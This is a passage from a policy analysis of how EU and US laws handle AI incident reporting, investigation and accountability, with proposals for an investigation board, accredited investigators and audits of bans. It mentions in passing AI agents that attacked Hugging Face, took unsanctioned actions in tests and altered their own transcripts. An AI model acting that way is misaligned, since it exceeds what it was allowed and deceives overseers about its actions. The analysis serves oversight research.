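The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Article 73 formally began to apply in August 2026, but it covers hardly any systems until the postponed rules take effect.

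California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's.

| Law | Who must report what | To whom | How fast | Who may investigate | Applies |
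|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models: serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the code) | AI Office | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | National regulator, or usually the AI Office if one company makes both model and system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | The same authority | In practice from December 2027 |
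| SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models: critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | As SB 53 | An office within New York's financial regulator | 72 hours | State attorney general | From January 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services: information suggesting a crime that threatens life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly | Police | Since February 2024 |
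| US law on child abuse material | Online services: apparent child abuse material they know about | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible | Police | In force |

Penalties can be much larger in the EU than in California. The Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

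American companies have also made voluntary promises, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump in September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will hire them before it is settled what they should check.

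### Two incidents under these laws

The laws would have required little in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had signed the EU code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but the attack came three weeks before the AI Office gained enforcement powers. If the code applied, its five-day limit would have started around 19 July, when OpenAI linked the attack on its own systems to its evaluation. OpenAI told the public two days later, so the code would mainly have added a root-cause analysis and regular updates. California's law would probably have applied only through its clause on models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents had altered their transcripts, but the outside investigators discovered this in August, and a lawyer could dispute whether it raised the risk enough. New York's law had not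 yet taken effect, and the other laws in the table cover different harms. None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report the warnings it received in May and June.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, nobody had been hurt when OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025, so there was no serious incident to report, and neither the AI Act's duty nor SB 53 had taken effect. After she killed eight people in February 2026, the EU code's ten-day limit for reporting deaths could have applied if ChatGPT had indirectly led to the killings, though it is doubtful that EU law reaches a shooting in Canada. Eight deaths are far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, and no one had lost control of a model. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is the only law in the table that might have required OpenAI to call the police before the shooting. If the shooter had lived in France, and if ChatGPT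 counts as a hosting service, OpenAI would have had to report any suspicion of a life-threatening crime, even if no attack seemed imminent.

### What the laws leave out

A crime committed with an AI system that works normally may not count as a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act's definition refers to "an incident or malfunctioning", so a malfunction isn't required, but the Act doesn't define "incident" on its own. In the ShinyHunters case, a regulator might call the theft of payment card records serious harm to property, and Anthropic could reply that the hackers, not Claude, caused the harm. The Commission's draft guidance on reporting doesn't settle the question for Claude because it covers only high-risk systems (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that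 malicious misuse gets relatively little attention in the Act, although the code requires extensive measures to prevent it. Developers could therefore probably choose not to disclose most of the cases in their threat reports.

The laws also leave a gap for models that a company has not released. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased model ran nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase suggests a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents contained. The Commission could point out that Article 55 also makes companies assess risks from a model's development. Settling the question in the Act itself would be better, since several of the worst agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests. California requires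 large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, but these summaries cover possible risks rather than actual incidents.

The laws also mostly don't cover near misses. The EU code, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but its reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents. An agent's failed attempt to break into a university's library can therefore go unreported, even if another agent later succeeds.

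The rules on preserving evidence start too late. Under Article 73, a company investigating a serious incident may not alter the AI system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. The rule is good but covers only high-risk systems. Since July 2026, the AI Office has also been able to order a company that makes both a model and the product built on it to keep data about that product. Neither rule would have saved the message board that OpenAI's repairs erased in early July, because nobody outside the company yet knew there was evidence to preserve.

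Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers routinely keep agents' activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agents used, and give them to investigators on request. Keeping every customer's conversations would seriously intrude on privacy, so lawmakers could start by requiring companies to keep logs of their own tests, which would be much less intrusive.

A regulator also needs to see the evidence. The AI Office can demand documents from a model's maker, request access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. For a product such as ChatGPT, it can also inspect the company's premises and demand explanations. If the company refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision, the daily penalty can reach 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $6.8 million for the company with a turnover of $50 billion. These powers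 are for checking whether a company has followed the Act, so the office would have to link an ignored alarm to a possible breach before using them to find out who ignored it.

The European Commission plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers if those fail (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Dialogue may get answers faster than a legal dispute would, but a company that holds the only records can disclose as little as it likes until the Commission is willing to compel it. California's Office of Emergency Services has weaker powers, because SB 53 gives it reports but no right to inspect the logs behind them.

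Little of this information reaches the public. EU law treats incident reports as confidential, and California's SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, California will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The EU code asks companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Secrecy may encourage franker reports, but a victim might never learn that the incident that harmed them was reported.

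These laws do the least for people whom a company wrongly accuses. Anyone can complain to a regulator that a company has broken the AI Act, but naming the wrong person in a threat report or referring an innocent user to the police does not obviously break it. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, including tools that help police assess whether someone will offend. Software that a developer uses on its own users, for its own purposes, appears to fall outside that category. Someone in the EU can use data protection law to request their records and have them corrected, and a person whom a company has publicly accused can sue for defamation, but in both cases the person must know about the accusation.

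### What happens after an incident

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether public oversight makes a difference. It records what companies, regulators, victims and others did after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
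| Lawsuit or other legal complaint | 176 | 17% |
| Punishment, such as a fine or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Change in law or company policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature withdrawn for good | 47 | 4% |

Companies responded mostly with statements and were more than four times as likely to make one as to change a product's design. Regulators and other government bodies took part in 220 of the 357 investigations, compared with 77 for the media and 72 for AI companies. Government bodies also imposed punishment in 101 of the 114 incidents that led to any.

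Xiao and colleagues conclude that cases brought by regulators are far more likely to have concrete consequences than those brought by private parties. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal and obtained a $5 billion fine. By contrast, after ProPublica journalists exposed a flawed system for predicting violence at New York's Rikers Island jail, the jail kept using it.

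Part of the difference arises because regulators can impose fines themselves and pick the cases they expect to win, while private lawsuits take years and few had ended when the study closed. So the finding doesn't prove that a regulator would have done better with the same case. It is consistent with the Hugging Face case, though, in which state attorneys general, unlike METR, could issue subpoenas.

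The figures are also rough. Like other incident databases, the repository misses whatever the news didn't cover, including fixes that companies made quietly. Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label the incidents, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 87% of actions and 79% of the people or bodies responsible. These errors could make the counts for rare responses, such as compensation, far from accurate. The gap between 541 statements and 65 cases of compensation is probably too large for labelling mistakes to explain.

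Journalists and victims still matter in cases that end up before a regulator. In South Korea, the journalist Ko Narin exposed the spread of sexual deepfakes in schools. After a public outcry, the government investigated the messaging app Telegram, and possessing such images became illegal. But only 29% of incidents involved action by more than one kind of participant, which weakens the hope that a network of public and private bodies will correct itself.

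### Whether public bodies could do the work

Legal powers are of little use to an agency that can't analyze the evidence. METR and Redwood's researchers needed about $400,000 worth of AI to review OpenAI's transcripts. A public investigator would need similar computing power and people who know how language models fail. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide.

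They also worry about the division of work between national regulators and the AI Office. The amended Act reduces this problem by giving the AI Office sole charge of most products that a company builds on its own model. But if a national regulator suspects such a product of breaking the rules, the office still has up to four months to decide whether to act, much longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which took less than three days.

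The Commission says the AI Office has built the structures and skills it needs to enforce the rules. The Act also lets the office appoint outside experts and auditors instead of employing every specialist permanently, and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. But many of the people with the right skills work for developers, used to, or hope to. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests of several companies' agents, shows that a government can hire capable researchers.

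### The short life of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a public board for investigating computer break-ins. President Joe Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 and modelled it loosely on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Its members were senior officials and experts from private companies. It could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

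Its best-known investigation concerned a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email, including the commerce secretary's. In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion "preventable" and said Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft had also published a theory of how the hackers got the key, and later realised it had no evidence for it. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

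A forum without legal force can achieve a lot. Microsoft cooperated, its president accepted responsibility before Congress, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. But Microsoft sells a great deal to the American government and had good reason to stay on good terms with it, and a company with less at stake might have declined to answer.

Private-sector members brought knowledge that the government needed, but also conflicts of interest. The board's deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the review of Microsoft, a competitor. That was a reasonable solution for one case, but conflicts would be harder to manage on an AI board, because a handful of companies compete with one another, share investors and hire one another's staff.

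Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, a Russian espionage campaign, but it reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead. The board's biggest weakness was that it had no law of its own protecting it. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, and it never finished.

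### Testing the proposals

Several reforms could fill these gaps. The table sets out how each would answer Bovens's four questions.

| Proposal | Who answers, and to whom | On what information | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public investigation board | Developers, to a board created by law | Records, models and testimony that the board can demand | Published findings and recommendations |
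| Guaranteed access for accredited investigators | Developers, to researchers whom a public body approves | Logs, models and staff, within limits the developer doesn't set | Publication, and penalties for refusing access |
| Licensing of private investigators | Investigators, to a licensing body | Complaints and inspections | Loss of the licence |
| Independent attribution body | Those who accuse a group or state, to a panel of experts | Evidence the accusers or victims choose to share | Public support or disagreement |
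| Public audit of referrals and bans | Developers, to a public auditor | A random sample of decisions | Published error rates and orders to correct mistakes |

#### A public investigation board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a better model than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was based on it. Congress created the NTSB and gave it the power to issue subpoenas. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and recordings after a crash. The airline and the manufacturer supply engineers to help, but the NTSB runs the investigation and keeps their lawyers and insurers out. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from one investigation after the company shared details with reporters.

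The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but leaves fines and new rules to others. Courts cannot admit its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so a company's employees can be more candid, and victims can still sue using the underlying facts. This is much better than keeping a forensic report secret under legal privilege, because the public can read the findings.

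If such a board had investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could not have limited the inquiry to 18 days or excluded its safeguards from it. The board would have asked who saw the warnings in May and June. It could also have examined the unsanctioned actions in the British government's tests.

An AI board would have to choose a few serious or instructive cases, including near misses, and leave the rest to developers. Air crashes are rare and obvious, whereas OpenAI alone had notified 100 organisations of unauthorised or disruptive activity by the end of September. The board would also need protection from the government of the day, which a law provides only in part. The transportation board kept working after the White House removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended, whereas the cyber board disappeared in a day.

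#### Access for accredited investigators

Lawmakers could give approved outsiders a right to investigate AI incidents without first creating a new agency. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who study systemic risks in the EU and have been vetted by a national regulator. ChatGPT joined that category of services in August 2026, so some researchers may soon be able to request its data. However, the law was not written for investigating single incidents, and a vetting process that takes months would be too slow for that.

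The EU code has a useful test that counts an evaluator as "independent external" only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. METR and Redwood's researchers used OpenAI's free credits and worried about future access. A legal right of access would remove most of that worry, because OpenAI could not punish a harsh report by not inviting them back.

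Employees would also need protection. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Lawmakers could extend that protection to staff who answer an accredited investigator's questions, so they would not have to guess whether they could be fired for answering truthfully.

Accredited access is probably the quickest of these reforms to set up, but it is weaker than a board because researchers can only publish what they find and leave others to act on it. Researchers would also see private conversations and commercial secrets, so they should face penalties for leaks.

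#### Licensing investigators

A licensing body could set standards for training, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and stop a dishonest investigator from working. Britain's licensing scheme for security guards left out in-house guards. A similar exemption for AI investigators would exclude the people at Anthropic and OpenAI who do most of the investigating.

A broad licensing requirement could do harm, however, because large developers would find it easier to comply than their critics would. It could cover work such as Transluce's, which used public records to find attempted attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, and Hugging Face's investigation of its own servers. Licensing makes more sense for investigators who read other people's private conversations or prepare evidence for a court. Even then, a licence would show only that the investigator was qualified. It would not establish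 that the finding was right or give anyone else access to the logs.

#### An independent attribution body

In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed an international consortium to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Its experts would come from technology companies and universities, and governments would not be members. Davis and colleagues hoped excluding governments would make the findings more credible than a state's accusations against its rival.

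Such a body could have helped with Anthropic's accusation against China in November 2025. Anthropic could have shown it the servers, working hours and other evidence in confidence, and its experts could have said publicly whether they agreed. The Chinese government would still have called the finding biased, but readers would not have had to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

The consortium would have no power to demand evidence, so an accuser with a weak case could decline to take part. Governments could reduce this problem by refusing to impose sanctions based on a private accusation that the consortium had not reviewed. The consortium would also face conflicts of interest, since Microsoft paid for the RAND study and companies like it would supply many of the experts. The proposal does little for agent incidents, in which the developer usually knows whose agent it was, or for an ordinary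 user who has lost an account.

#### Auditing referrals and bans

A public auditor would suit these ordinary decisions much better, because there are too many to investigate one by one. The auditor could draw a random sample, read the evidence the company had at the time, and decide whether it followed its own rules and the law.

The sample would not have to be large. Suppose an auditor checked a random 1,000 of the 11.4 million bans that Anthropic imposed in the first half of 2026 and found that 50 were wrong. The estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way, or roughly 410,000 to 730,000 wrongful bans. Anthropic's appeal figures can't provide such an estimate because they leave out wrongly banned people who never appealed.

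Referrals to the police are fewer and more serious. OpenAI made just over 200 in three months, so an auditor could read them all, compare them with what the police found, and check whether the company had sent the whole conversation. The police would have to share outcomes with the auditor, at least in confidence. If the company wrongly reported someone, the auditor should tell that person, unless this would endanger someone or damage an investigation. The auditor should also be able to order the company to correct its records and notify everyone who received the accusation.

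The auditor would also have to sample cases where the company saw a possible threat and decided not to call the police. An audit limited to the referrals OpenAI made in 2025 would have missed the Tumbler Ridge account.
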